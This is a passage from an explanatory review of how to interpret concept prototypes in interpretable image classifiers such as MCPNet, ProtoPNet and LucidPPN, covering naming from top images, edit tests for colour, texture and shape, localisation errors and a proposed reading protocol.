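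Such explanations can help people understand a classifier, but they don't always. In one study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With CRP they were right in 89 percent of the cases where it had and 73 percent of those where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, a common type of heat map, the figures were 75 and 53 percent. In another study, people learned to predict whether a model would classify an image as a husky or a wolf. By the last session they were right 96 percent of the time with CRAFT and 63 percent without explanations. But when the classes were red fox and kit fox, they were right 49 percent of the time with CRAFT and 59 percent without explanations.

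One argument for built-in prototypes is that post hoc methods require many choices that affect the result. The prototypes depend on the sampled pictures and the number of clusters, and their estimated importance depends on whether one uses Sobol indices, gradients or relevance. Kowal and colleagues themselves warn that explanations of the same model may disagree, with no agreed way to choose between them. In MCPNet, the prototypes' contributions make up the whole class distance, so their importance doesn't have to be estimated separately. Training also reduces the overlap between MCPNet's prototypes, whereas a post hoc method has to work with whatever overlap the trained network already has.

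Training a network to produce prototypes also changes the features those prototypes explain. MCPNet's class loss changes even stage 1, so its prototypes are weak evidence about ordinary networks. This is not a defect when the classifier itself uses the prototypes.

Post hoc extraction is the only option for a model that already exists. Built-in prototypes are better for a new classifier whose every decision has to be traceable, provided people can work out what the prototypes mean. Post hoc methods can help with that. For example, tracing relevance back from a stage 4 prototype in an MCPNet could show whether a match between two heads came mainly from colour channels, which can't be determined from the prototype's contribution to the class distance.

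## Reading a prototype: from its strongest images to a name

A concept prototype in MCPNet's ResNet-50 is a list of 32 numbers. To name a prototype, Wang and colleagues use a program that calculates its response to every image in the dataset and picks the five images with the highest values. The program then lays the response map over each image so that the well-matched regions stay visible. This map holds the cosine similarity at every grid position, before the program takes the maximum. A person looks for what the visible regions have in common and chooses a word for it, such as "white" or "goat".

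The classifier uses the prototype's response to each picture, including thousands of pictures with middling responses, and never uses the name. Five images are fewer than two in 10,000 of the AWA2 training set, so a name based on them is a guess about how the prototype responds to all the others, and it can be wrong in several ways.

### The names in MCPNet

The names in *MCPNet* follow the expected order, from colours in shallow stages to animals in deep ones, but they come from different networks.

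| Name | Depth | Network |
|---|---|---|
| White, green | Shallow stages | MCPNet trained on a tenth of the ImageNet training pictures |
| Edges (two prototypes) | Stage 2 | Variant without the CKA loss, trained on birds |
| White bird's head (two prototypes) | Stage 3 | Variant without the CKA loss, trained on birds |
| Goats, Shetland sheepdogs | Deep stages | MCPNet trained on a tenth of the ImageNet training pictures |

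The "brown color" in the background section's bobcat example is another colour name. For a different picture, Wang and colleagues describe a stage 4 concept more cautiously as "potentially interpreted as sheep".

The edges and white heads come from a model without the CKA loss, which keeps the segments apart. The paper presents them as examples of a fault, because several prototypes had learned the same thing. They show that stages 2 and 3 can encode edges and heads, but not what the prototypes of the complete model encode.

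All the names are the researchers' own readings of examples they selected. They don't report how many of the 120 prototypes had an obvious name, or whether other people would have chosen the same words. The order from colours to animals agrees with the studies of ordinary networks, which makes it more credible. But expectations can also influence which name someone chooses. Someone who sees five white goats will probably write "white" if they know the prototype comes from stage 1, and "goat" if they know it comes from stage 4.

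### Why five images fit several names

Suppose the five strongest images for a stage 4 prototype show white goats on grass, and the visible region covers the head and some of the background. The names "goat", "horns", "white fur" and "pale animal on green" all fit.

More images help rule out coincidences. If 80 percent of the goat pictures in a dataset show grass and a prototype responds only to goats' heads, there is still about a one-in-three chance that all five images show grass. With 20 images, the chance is about 1 percent. But no number of ordinary photographs can separate properties that always occur together, such as a goat's horns and ears, so separating them requires edited pictures.

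Elhadri and colleagues describe the same problem in part-prototype models, which usually show a prototype as a rectangular patch. In one of their examples, a ProtoPNet judges housing price levels from pictures of neighbourhoods. Its patches are so large that each contains several elements of the scene, and a reader can't tell which one matters. They warn that this invites confirmation bias, because readers may pick the element they already believed to be important.

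Showing several patches for each prototype makes the visual pattern easier to see, but the reader still has to work out which concept the patches share. Elhadri and colleagues illustrate this with a brown thrasher, a North American songbird, by comparing the original ProtoPool, which shows one example for each prototype, with a version that shows several. LucidPPN, a newer model, provides part of the answer by treating colour separately, but it leaves shape and texture unexplained.

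Some prototypes also respond to more than one thing. If a prototype responds to goats and, slightly less strongly, to white birds, its five strongest images may all show goats. The name "goat" then describes those five images correctly but leaves out the prototype's response to white birds.

### Null prototypes

Some of MCPNet's prototypes don't seem to represent anything. Wang and colleagues identify one such null prototype in stage 3 and four in stage 4 among the AWA2 examples in the supplement to *MCPNet*. The supplement's figure shows only a sample of each stage's prototypes, so we can't tell from these counts how common null prototypes are overall.

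Wang and colleagues suggest that the network needs fewer concepts than there are segments, which leaves some segments without a concept to represent. In support, they observe fewer null prototypes on Caltech101 and CUB-200-2011, where the classes are harder to distinguish. The CKA loss may also contribute, because a segment with no consistent pattern does not overlap with any other.

A null prototype can be hard to recognise by eye because any five photographs from AWA2 have something in common. They all show animals, and many show grass or trees. A reader who expects to find a concept may well mistake these shared features for one.

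The responses are a better guide. Wang and colleagues measure how well a prototype distinguishes the classes by calculating the standard deviation of its strength across the class references. A null prototype should score close to zero, but so would a prototype for blue sky if sky were equally common in pictures of every animal. The spread across individual pictures distinguishes the two prototypes, because the sky prototype's responses still vary between pictures.

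### Duplicate prototypes

Duplicate prototypes show up as two rows of images with the same theme. In the variant without the CKA loss, prototypes 1 and 5 of stage 2 both respond to edges, and prototypes 4 and 5 of stage 3 both respond to white birds' heads. Counting each row as a separate concept will overestimate how many the classifier uses.

Comparing the top five images is an unreliable way to find duplicate prototypes. A dataset may contain hundreds of images of white heads that produce almost the same response, so tiny differences determine which five come first, and two duplicates can have no top image in common. A prototype for white and one for heads could also share all five images but differ on most others. Correlating the two prototypes' responses across all images avoids both errors.

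The CKA loss works only within a stage, so a complete MCPNet can still have one prototype for white in stage 1 and another in stage 4. Someone who names the stage 4 prototype "goat" will not notice that both are prototypes for white.

In part-prototype models, duplicates have another cause. Elhadri and colleagues explain that early models such as ProtoPNet gave every class a fixed number of prototypes. When an object part is typical of several classes, each of them needs its own prototype for that part.

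### Where the match is

The response map of a stage 4 prototype has only 49 values. The program stretches the map to cover a picture 224 pixels wide, which puts neighbouring values 32 pixels apart. Each value can depend on most or all of the picture, so when a bright spot falls on a goat's head, something elsewhere may have caused the match. In stage 1, each value depends only on pixels within 17 pixels of the centre of its field, so a bright spot is always close to its cause.

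In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this error is in four part-prototype classifiers. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, TesNet (which represents each class by its own subspace) and ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree). For every test picture in CUB-200-2011, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10 percent of its enlarged map. Then they changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps calculated to lower the similarity. If the match depended only on what was in the box, these changes would have no effect.

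| Classifier | Shift of the box | Fall in similarity | Prototypes of other classes that overtake it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoPNet with VGG-16 | 17.9% | 7.0% | 1.2 | 71.0%, 64.9% |
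| ProtoPNet with both remedies | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |

All rows except the fifth use ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The shift is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes before and after the change. ProtoPNet's average IoU is 0.76. Two boxes of equal size with that IoU share 86 percent of their area, so the box usually moves only a little. The loss of similarity is more troubling, because ProtoPNet's best match loses almost a quarter of its value through changes to pixels that the explanation leaves out.

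The loss is only 7 percent with VGG-16. Sacha and colleagues think the likely reason is its narrower receptive field, which is 212 pixels wide, compared with 899 for ResNet-34 by the formula in the background section. This fits the idea that location errors grow with the receptive field, and therefore with depth.

The similarity formula also affects robustness. ProtoPNet's logarithm rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so a slight change in a vector can greatly lower a high score. TesNet instead projects the vectors onto the prototypes. It remained about as robust when Sacha and colleagues trained it without two of its special losses, and they suspect that the projection is the main reason for its robustness. MCPNet's cosine similarity is closer to TesNet's formula than to ProtoPNet's, so its deep prototypes may be fairly robust too, but the benchmark predates MCPNet and doesn't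 include it.

These changes are also a worst case, because they are designed to lower a prototype's response and ordinary backgrounds aren't. The outside pixels can matter as much as these results show, but they probably matter less in ordinary images.

The last row of the table combines two remedies. The first runs the picture through the network again with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This lengthens training by about 40 percent on average. The second covers random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise. Used alone, it reduced the loss of similarity to 5.0 percent and raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.4 to 78.6 percent. It adds almost no training time, so it would be a sensible first experiment for MCPNet.

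### Tracing a match back to its pixels

A better map can also help when retraining isn't possible. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, propose prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a match back through the network instead of stretching the 7 by 7 grid. It starts with the similarity at the best-matching position and divides it among the channels there. Channels in which the picture and the prototype nearly agree receive more:

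share of channel c = [1 / (d_c + ε)] / Σ [1 / (d_k + ε)]

Here d_c is the squared difference between picture and prototype in channel c, and the sum runs over all channels k. If two channels have squared differences of 0.1 and 0.3, the first receives 75 percent of the similarity. Layer-wise relevance propagation then carries the shares back to the pixels, as in CRP. MCPNet would need a different rule for splitting the similarity among channels. Its cosine similarity is a sum of one product per channel, so those products could serve as the shares.

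Gautam and colleagues show the difference with a horse photograph that has a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. ProtoPNet's enlarged map for one of the horse prototypes highlights that corner, but it doesn't show whether the grass or the watermark matters. The PRP map assigns high relevance to the watermark.

An experiment with traffic signs provides stronger evidence that enlarged maps mislead. Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square to every stop sign in the training set and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for stop signs. It recognised all the test stop signs with a square but only 6.5 percent of those without one, so it depended heavily on the square. None of the ten enlarged maps clearly marked the square, though two seemed to cover part of it. Removing those two prototypes reduced accuracy on signs with squares to 21.6 percent, but retuning the weights of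 the other eight raised it to 88.8 percent. Those eight must also have carried information about the square, although their maps gave little indication of this.

In a second network, only half the training stop signs had a square. The PRP maps for one test picture highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though less strongly for three. Removing the two suspected prototypes had no effect on recognition of signs with squares, but this is weak evidence about the other eight. The network also recognised 94.6 percent of the signs without squares, so it could rely on the sign itself. PRP maps depend on the rules chosen for dividing relevance, and covering the region they highlight is a useful check.

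### Do MCPNet's prototypes isolate regions?

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes MCPNet for relying on abstract concept prototypes instead of distinct parts. It argues that this makes high-level attributes harder to interpret, because a reader can't easily tell which regions the model attends to.

The OPAL paper doesn't test this objection. Its accuracy tables include MCPNet, which reaches 83.5 percent on CUB-200-2011, compared with 85.6 percent for OPAL. But MCPNet is missing from the table that compares how reliably prototypes match body parts. That table has two scores, both based on the body parts marked in CUB-200-2011. Consistency is high when a prototype matches the same body part in different pictures of its class, and stability is high when the match stays on that part after noise is added to the picture.

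| Model | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

The low scores of several models show that part prototypes don't always match a clear part. A name such as "wing", chosen from a few examples of a ProtoPNet prototype, may well not fit other pictures of the same species. The consistency score would have to be adapted for MCPNet, because its prototypes don't belong to a class. It could, for example, be calculated over all the pictures in which the prototype has a high response.

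Carretero and colleagues also measure whether the prototypes of a class all have their strongest match at the same position:

collapse = 1 − (number of different positions − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

For example, five prototypes with their best matches at three positions score 0.5. The score would be easy to calculate for MCPNet. Its stage 4 has 64 prototypes but only 49 positions, so the score would be at least 0.24. A much higher score would support the objection for prototypes named after body parts. Other prototypes can share a position without this being a fault, since a sheep's white colour and woolly texture are in the same place.

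OPAL's explanations are also open to the criticism by Sacha and colleagues. OPAL finds the position with the strongest match in the last feature map, marks the corresponding patch of the picture, and treats that patch as the exact evidence. But the value at that position can depend on pixels far outside the patch. The objection to MCPNet is therefore plausible for deep prototypes, but it applies in part to any method that reads locations from a deep feature map.

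### Captions from a language model

MCPNet++ automates the naming. According to its project page, it collects images with a high response to a concept, along with the patches where the response is strongest. A large language model then writes several short descriptions of what these images and patches might have in common. Wang, Wang and Chiu present this range of descriptions as more flexible than a single fixed label.

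The page states that the concepts align closely with human understanding, but it reports no measurement of the captions' accuracy. It shows how editing a picture changes the responses, which illustrates the link between captions and responses for a few chosen examples.

A language model can describe thousands of prototypes without the fatigue or the hopes for a particular result that can affect a researcher's descriptions. But it works from the same kind of evidence as a person looking at the top five images. If the strongest images all show white goats on grass, it's impossible to tell from them which property matters. A model that has learned what prototypes usually look like might also be biased toward familiar names.

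Several captions summarize ambiguous evidence more accurately than one, but they are harder to prove wrong. If the captions for one prototype are "white fur", "goat" and "horned animal", almost any strong response to a farm animal will match one of them. A fair test would score each caption separately on pictures that the language model hasn't seen. Someone would use the caption to predict which of two pictures produces the stronger response, then check the prediction against the network's actual responses.

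### Can people predict the responses?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) used a similar test for single channels of a convolutional network. Participants looked at images that strongly activate a channel and then predicted its response to other images. Guessing would have been right half the time. The same participants did this with photographs and with synthetic images optimised to activate the channel as strongly as possible.

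Participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images. With photographs they were more accurate, faster and more confident. The advantage of photographs held in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for channels picked either by hand or at random. MCPNet's use of real photographs is therefore a good choice at most depths.

The number of images also mattered. Participants' accuracy dropped to 65 percent when they saw only one synthetic image per channel. This supports showing more than one example, though it doesn't establish how many are enough.

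Predicting a response is also easier than naming its cause. A participant who has seen five white goats on grass will correctly choose another white goat on grass over a red car, whether the channel responds to goats, whiteness or grass. The study supports the idea that strong images carry useful information about a channel, but it can't confirm a name such as "goat". People might also predict MCPNet's prototypes better or worse than single channels, because these prototypes are directions across 32 channels that the network learned with special losses.

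Other research suggests that people and prototype models often disagree about what looks alike. Elhadri and colleagues report that a human study of ProtoTree by Kim (not the first author of the TCAV paper) found a clear mismatch. In one example, ProtoTree gives similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to a bird picture and prototypes that many people would consider quite different. A high score is therefore a poor reason to trust a prototype's name if the matching regions don't look alike.

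### A reading protocol

The following steps guard against most of these errors. They require only the trained network, a set of pictures that weren't used to train it, and three people.

1. Calculate the prototype's response to every picture. If the responses barely vary, treat the prototype as null. If they correlate almost perfectly with those of another prototype, treat the two as one.
2. Show the first reader the 20 strongest images without the stage number. The reader writes down every name that fits, including names for the background.
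3. Sort all pictures by response and draw 20 at random from the middle fifth. Cross out the names that fit these pictures as well as they fit the strongest ones.
4. For stages 3 and 4, trace the match back to the pixels with a method such as PRP. Cover the highlighted region and check that the response falls.
5. Show the same pictures to a second reader who hasn't seen the first reader's names, and compare the two lists.
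6. Give someone who has seen none of these pictures only the name and 20 new pairs of pictures. For each pair, this person picks the one that should have the higher response.

The middle of the range matters because most pictures lie there, and small differences between their responses can still affect a classification. Suppose the strongest images for a prototype show goats, the middle ones show sheep, pale dogs and snowy rocks, and dark goats appear near the bottom. "White and rough" is then a better name than "goat", which the strongest images alone would not show.

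Mixing in some rows of randomly chosen pictures at steps 2 and 5 helps. If readers confidently name these too, their names for the real prototypes deserve less trust. Readers are most likely to disagree about textures; in the study by Zhou and colleagues, raters rejected automatic labels for textures much more often than for objects.

For the last step, a person who guesses will get at least 15 of the 20 pairs right about 2 percent of the time. So 15 is a reasonable pass mark for one prototype, but among 120 prototypes, two or three would pass by luck. A test of all 120 should use more pairs or a higher mark. The pairs should also include some pictures from the middle of the range, because choosing between the strongest and weakest images is too easy.

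The attribute labels in AWA2 and CUB-200-2011, which MCPNet doesn't use in training, provide another way to check a prototype's name without more readers. If a prototype named "white" responds no more strongly to white birds than to brown ones, the name is wrong. A strong correlation with the label is less conclusive evidence that the name is right, because white birds may also share a shape or a habitat.

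At ten minutes per prototype, each reader needs 20 hours for the 120 prototypes of a ResNet-50, so it makes sense to start with those that contribute most to the classifications in question.

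## Testing whether a prototype responds to colour, texture or shape

A prototype's name implies how the prototype should respond to new pictures. If a prototype responds to the colour brown, its response should fall when a picture loses its colour and stay about the same when only the texture changes. Anyone with access to the trained network can check this by editing one property of a picture and comparing the prototype's responses to the original and edited versions.

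The strongest images are still useful for finding names to test. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of patches that all share a shade of blue. Changing the blue would show whether the colour matters. The next table suggests edits for four names from the examples in *MCPNet*. Each edit has a control, a second edit of similar strength that should make little difference if the name is right.

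| Name | Edit that should lower the response | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Convert the picture to greyscale | Smooth away the fine texture but keep the colour |
| White | Tint the white areas | Tint the background equally strongly |
| Dapple | Smooth away the spots | Shift the colour of the coat |
| Bobcat | Cut the picture into squares and shuffle them | Convert the picture to greyscale |

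Greyscale conversion can't test whether a prototype named "white" responds to that colour, because white fur looks the same afterwards. Controls are necessary because almost any edit lowers the response a little. Researchers usually test pictures that produce very strong responses, which have more room to fall than to rise.

### The relative drop

A simple measure of an edit's effect is the share of the response that disappears:

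relative drop = (original response − edited response) / original response

A drop of zero means the edit did not change the response, and a negative drop means the response rose. In this invented example, each response is an average over 100 pictures that match the prototype well.

| Prototype | Original | Greyscale | Drop | Shuffled squares | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 50% | 0.80 | 2% |
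| Stage 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 7% | 0.30 | 60% |

The stage 1 prototype loses half its response without colour, so it depends on colour. We don't know which colour it prefers. We also don't know whether it responds to an area of colour or to a boundary between colours, because an edge between red and green areas of equal brightness also disappears in greyscale.

The 2 percent drop after shuffling is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the squares are 56 pixels wide. In ResNet-50, a stage 1 position has a receptive field 35 pixels wide, and 400 of the 3,136 positions have a field entirely inside one square. Shuffling moves the values at these positions but doesn't change them. A prototype for narrow stripes or the tip of an ear could therefore pass this test as easily as a prototype for orange. Squares 8 pixels wide would break up every field and make the test more informative.

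The stage 4 prototype barely depends on colour, but it does depend on some arrangement that shuffling destroys. That could be the outline of the animal, the position of the eyes above the muzzle, or an animal standing on grass. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet. To check whether these edges cause the drop, a researcher can leave the squares in place and draw thin lines where the cuts would be.

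The size of a relative drop depends on the scale's zero point. The example uses cosine similarities, but MCPNet rescales the cosine so that 0 becomes 0.5, which would make the four drops 23, 1, 3 and 26 percent. It is better to use the cosine before rescaling, or at least to compare drops only on the same scale.

Because MCPNet takes the highest value in the picture, the best match can also move. If someone turns a fox's fur grey but leaves an orange leaf beside it, a prototype for orange may match the leaf instead, and the response will hardly fall. It therefore makes sense to record both the drop at the original position, which shows what that match depended on, and the drop in the maximum, which shows how much the value passed to the classifier changed.

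### Five edits on 2,000 prototypes

The most systematic edit test of prototypes is in Nauta, Jutte and colleagues' *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). They trained a ProtoPNet on the CUB-200-2011 bird images, using the convolutional network DenseNet-121, and tested all 2,000 of its prototypes with five edits.

| Property | Edit |
|---|---|
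| Contrast | Blend every pixel with the picture's mean grey value |
| Saturation | Blend the picture with its greyscale version |
| Hue | Shift all colours along the colour circle |
| Texture | Smooth fine detail with a noise-removal filter |
| Shape | Bend the picture along horizontal and vertical sine waves |

Nauta and colleagues adjusted the edits until each one moved the network's feature vectors by the same average distance, so that a strong hue shift would not be compared with a faint blur. For MCPNet, a researcher would have to repeat this adjustment at every stage, because two edits that move the stage 4 vectors equally far may move the stage 1 vectors by very different distances.

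They define the importance of a property for one picture as the similarity before the edit minus the similarity after it, measured at the same position. ProtoPNet's similarity is a logarithm, so for close matches the difference is the logarithm of the factor by which the squared distance grew. An importance of 0.69 means the squared distance doubled. A relative drop would be misleading, because the same doubling would look small for a strong match and large for a weak one.

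For a prototype's overall score, they average over all training pictures and give more weight to pictures that match it well:

overall importance = Σ gₖ (gₖ − ĝₖ) / Σ gₖ

Here gₖ is picture k's similarity to the prototype before the edit, and ĝₖ is its similarity after it. Suppose one picture falls from 4 to 3, and another, which doesn't contain the pattern, stays at 1. The plain average drop is 0.5, but the average weighted by gₖ is 0.8, because pictures without the pattern count for less.

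Most scores were positive, so removing a property usually lowered the similarity. Saturation and contrast had little influence on most prototypes. The scores for shape, texture and especially hue varied widely, so some prototypes depend heavily on these properties and others hardly at all. Colour can be the main thing a prototype responds to, even in the last layer of a bird classifier.

Some prototypes respond to something other than their patch suggests. One that shows red webbed feet responded mainly to hue and little to shape, although a person might take it for a prototype of swimming birds. Its best matches among other species also had red feet. Another shows a red eye, but its hue score was low and it also matched birds with black eyes. The matched birds shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. In both cases the matches from other species agree with the scores, although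 Nauta and colleagues chose these examples themselves.

Prototypes that look alike can depend on different properties. Of four prototypes for the white pelican, one responds mainly to shape and contrast, two to hue, and one to texture. Different pictures can also match the same prototype for different reasons. One prototype scored highest for shape overall, but some of its strong matches depended on hue, texture or contrast. An overall score should therefore be reported with the spread of scores across pictures.

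The paper's evidence that the scores are stable is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues calculated one set of scores from the training images and another from the test images, and concluded that the two sets don't differ, citing p-values close to zero from a Welch t-test. Such p-values normally indicate a difference. Correlating the prototypes' training and test scores would be a better check.

### The edited wolf in MCPNet++

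The project page for *MCPNet++* shows how multi-level prototypes respond to image edits, using two pairs of pictures with the concept responses before and after each edit. The first pair illustrates how the responses change when the picture visibly changes. The second shows the wolf from the section on training, which the network classified as a fox until an edit turned its fur grey.

The page reports one error corrected this way and gives no success rate. The *MCPNet++* code repository has scripts for displaying prototypes, writing captions, measuring accuracy and explaining a picture, but its instructions don't mention any for testing edits. The wolf example therefore illustrates what an edit can do, but we can't infer from it how often fur colour causes such errors.

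A single changed label is also hard to interpret without a control. MCPNet++ may have given fox and wolf almost equal scores for this picture, in which case many small edits could have changed the label. The page describes the edit only as "Turn Fur Grey". If an image generator repainted the fur, it may have changed the texture as well as the colour.

A proper measurement would be to turn the fur grey in every picture of a wolf that the network misclassifies as a fox, and count how many labels become correct. The comparison would be to turn the background grey in the same pictures instead. Correctly classified foxes should also be given grey fur, because a network that relies on fur colour should then misclassify some of them as wolves. Recording the responses at all four stages would show which prototypes responded differently.

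### Separating colour by design

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this problem with a part-prototype model that has two branches. One receives a greyscale picture and can use only shape and texture. The other receives the colour picture shrunk to a small grid and processes each pixel on its own, so it can use colour but can't detect patterns.

Both branches calculate a similarity map for every part of every class, such as the head of a particular species. The program multiplies the two maps position by position and keeps the highest product for each part. The class score is the average of these products. If a head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product at that position is 0.18, and a reader can see that the poor colour match lowered it.

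Comparing the greyscale branch with the whole model shows how much colour adds to accuracy, in percent:

| Model | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale branch alone | 80.4 | 91.7 | 78.6 | 93.6 |
| Both branches | 81.8 | 91.7 | 78.9 | 95.3 |

Colour helps a little with birds and flowers and not at all with cars, which is plausible because the same model of car comes in many colours. The 0.3-point gain for dogs is no larger than the usual variation between training runs. The gains are small partly because training pushes the greyscale branch to classify as well as it can without colour.

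Pach and colleagues also tested birds in false colours. They rotated the hues of each picture at random and then corrected every pixel's brightness.

| Model | Original birds | False colours | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% | 37% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% | 12% |
| Greyscale branch of LucidPPN | 80.3% | 80.3% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is guaranteed, because the brightness correction leaves the greyscale picture unchanged. Colour adds only about 1.5 points to LucidPPN's accuracy, but false colours lower its accuracy by 10 points, to well below that of its own greyscale branch. A large drop after an edit therefore shows that a model uses a property, but the model might do almost as well without it. Similarly, a prototype can lose half its response in greyscale even if the classifier could recognise the animal from its shape.

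Pach and colleagues measure how selective the colour branch is by giving it 125 evenly spaced colours and counting how many produce a low similarity. A similar test would suit MCPNet's stage 1 prototypes. Running plain images, each a different colour, through the network would show which colour a prototype prefers, which the greyscale edit can't show.

The separation seems to help people slightly. Sixty participants, 30 for each model, saw the evidence for two classes and predicted which one the model had chosen. They were right 67.9 percent of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0 percent with PIP-Net, against 50 percent for guessing. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). In the main comparison, LucidPPN classified birds about three percentage points less accurately than PIP-Net.

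### Edits with side effects

Most edits change more than the property they target. A hue shift, for example, can also change brightness. The greyscale formula that Pach and colleagues use gives pure yellow a brightness of 226 out of 255. Shifting that yellow a tenth of the way around the colour circle towards red gives an orange with a brightness of 136. Nauta and colleagues used hue shifts of up to about this size and don't mention correcting for brightness. A high hue score for a yellow prototype may therefore partly reflect the change in brightness.

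The other edits have similar problems. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing away texture can slightly alter shape. Bending a picture stretches its texture as well as its outlines. The best control is an edit that produces only the side effect. For example, to test hue, a researcher can compare a hue shift with a change in brightness alone.

Edited pictures can also be so unlike the training photographs that the network behaves erratically. A prototype may then respond less even if it doesn't depend on the edited property. Nauta and colleagues kept their edits mild for this reason, but a mild edit may be too weak to test a prototype's name, since orange fur can still look orange after a small hue shift. Trying several strengths helps, because the response of a prototype that depends on colour should fall further as the shift grows. The dispute over texture bias is partly about the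 same difficulty of drawing conclusions from artificial pictures.

### Differences that people can't see

Chen and colleagues intended ProtoPNet's reasoning to agree with how people describe their own thinking. This requires that patches with similar representations in the network also look similar to people, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) show in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this can fail in both directions.

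In their first experiment, they added noise to bird pictures, calculated to make a prototype match a different place. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head moved from the head to the stomach, where its similarity was even higher. In a test on 200 correctly classified pictures, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. At least one moved in 99.5 percent of the pictures with ResNet-18 and 93 percent with ResNet-34. Like the pixel changes Sacha and colleagues used, this noise is a worst case.

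In the second, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen bird species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species uncompressed. This could happen in practice if the pictures came from different sources. They tested the network on pictures with and without the same pattern of compression. For the networks in the last two columns, they compressed each training picture with a probability of 50 percent, whatever its species.

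| Network | Half of species compressed in training: same pattern in test | No added compression in test | Random compression in training: half of species compressed in test | No added compression in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

In the first two columns, accuracy falls by between 31 and 36 points, although the pictures look almost the same to people. The networks probably learned to treat compression marks as a sign of the 100 compressed species. When the marks are missing, the networks would then tend to rule out the right species for half of the test pictures. In Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, the similarity to the best-matching prototype also fell sharply. The displayed patches still showed parts of birds, so people could not tell from them that compression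 mattered.

In an edit test, the original and edited pictures should have the same file format and quality, because otherwise a drop in the prototype's response may come from saving the file rather than from the edit. A filter that smooths away texture also removes compression marks, so if smoothing lowers the response of a prototype named "feathers", a researcher should check whether recompressing the picture also lowers it.

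### Training against the problem

Matched augmentation, which here means compressing training pictures at random, works well (last two columns of the table). It shrinks the gap between the two kinds of test picture to less than two points. On pictures without added compression, accuracy is within two points of a normally trained ProtoPNet with the same network. The similarities also become more stable, though some unexplained changes remain.

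Protecting prototypes against deliberate noise reduces accuracy more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks on pictures with added adversarial noise, which reduced the share of pictures in which a prototype moved from 99.5 to 34 percent for ResNet-18 and from 93 to 27 percent for ResNet-34. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by about 20 points in both networks. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that clusters part prototypes into groups of concepts. It reports better stability and robustness when something covers part of the object or an attacker alters the picture.

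One could also add greyscale and shuffled pictures to MCPNet's training data, so that edited pictures would no longer be unfamiliar to the network. But training on many greyscale animals may make the network rely less on colour and so change its prototypes. The test would then be more dependable, but its results would apply to a different network. To explain an existing classifier, it is better to leave the weights unchanged and use control edits.

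### Bird prototypes made from cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the prototypes instead of the pictures. They trained three versions of ProtoViT, a part-prototype model built on a vision transformer, to recognise 200 bird species. Then they replaced each prototype vector with the most similar vector from a collection of car photographs and trained the models further. The most accurate version still recognised 85.7 percent of the birds, down from 87.2 percent. The other two fell from 86.1 to 83.6 percent and from 84.5 to 77.8 percent.

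Some of the resulting explanations look absurd. In one, the most important evidence that a bird is a least auklet is the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scores 3.23 out of 4. Others are easier to accept, such as a match between the blue parts of a lazuli bunting and the blue parts of a car. Baniecki and Biecek warn that these seem more plausible because of confirmation bias.

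I think the experiment is stronger evidence about the displayed patches than about the vectors. The classifier uses only the vectors, and Baniecki and Biecek chose car vectors as close as possible to the originals. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the patch displayed for a prototype explains what the prototype matches. But the vectors may still encode something simple, such as blue. Whichever patch is displayed, an edit test can check this by changing the blue in the bird picture and recalculating the similarity.

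This manipulation relies on a training step that ties each prototype to a patch. Baniecki and Biecek note that PIP-Net is safe from the manipulation because it has no such step. MCPNet doesn't have one either, but people reading its prototypes face the same risk of confirmation bias.

Baniecki and Biecek found another way to mislead users of PIP-Net, by training it to change its diagnosis of skin lesions whenever a small marker appeared in a corner of the picture, while keeping the marker out of the explanation. In the version based on ConvNeXt-tiny, the marker changed 91 percent of the diagnoses, and accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 0.1 points. Editing colour, texture and shape in normal pictures would not reveal this, because those pictures don't contain the marker and an edit test can find only the kinds of dependence that someone thought to test.

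### Which depths the tests cover

Almost all of this evidence concerns prototypes from the end of a network.

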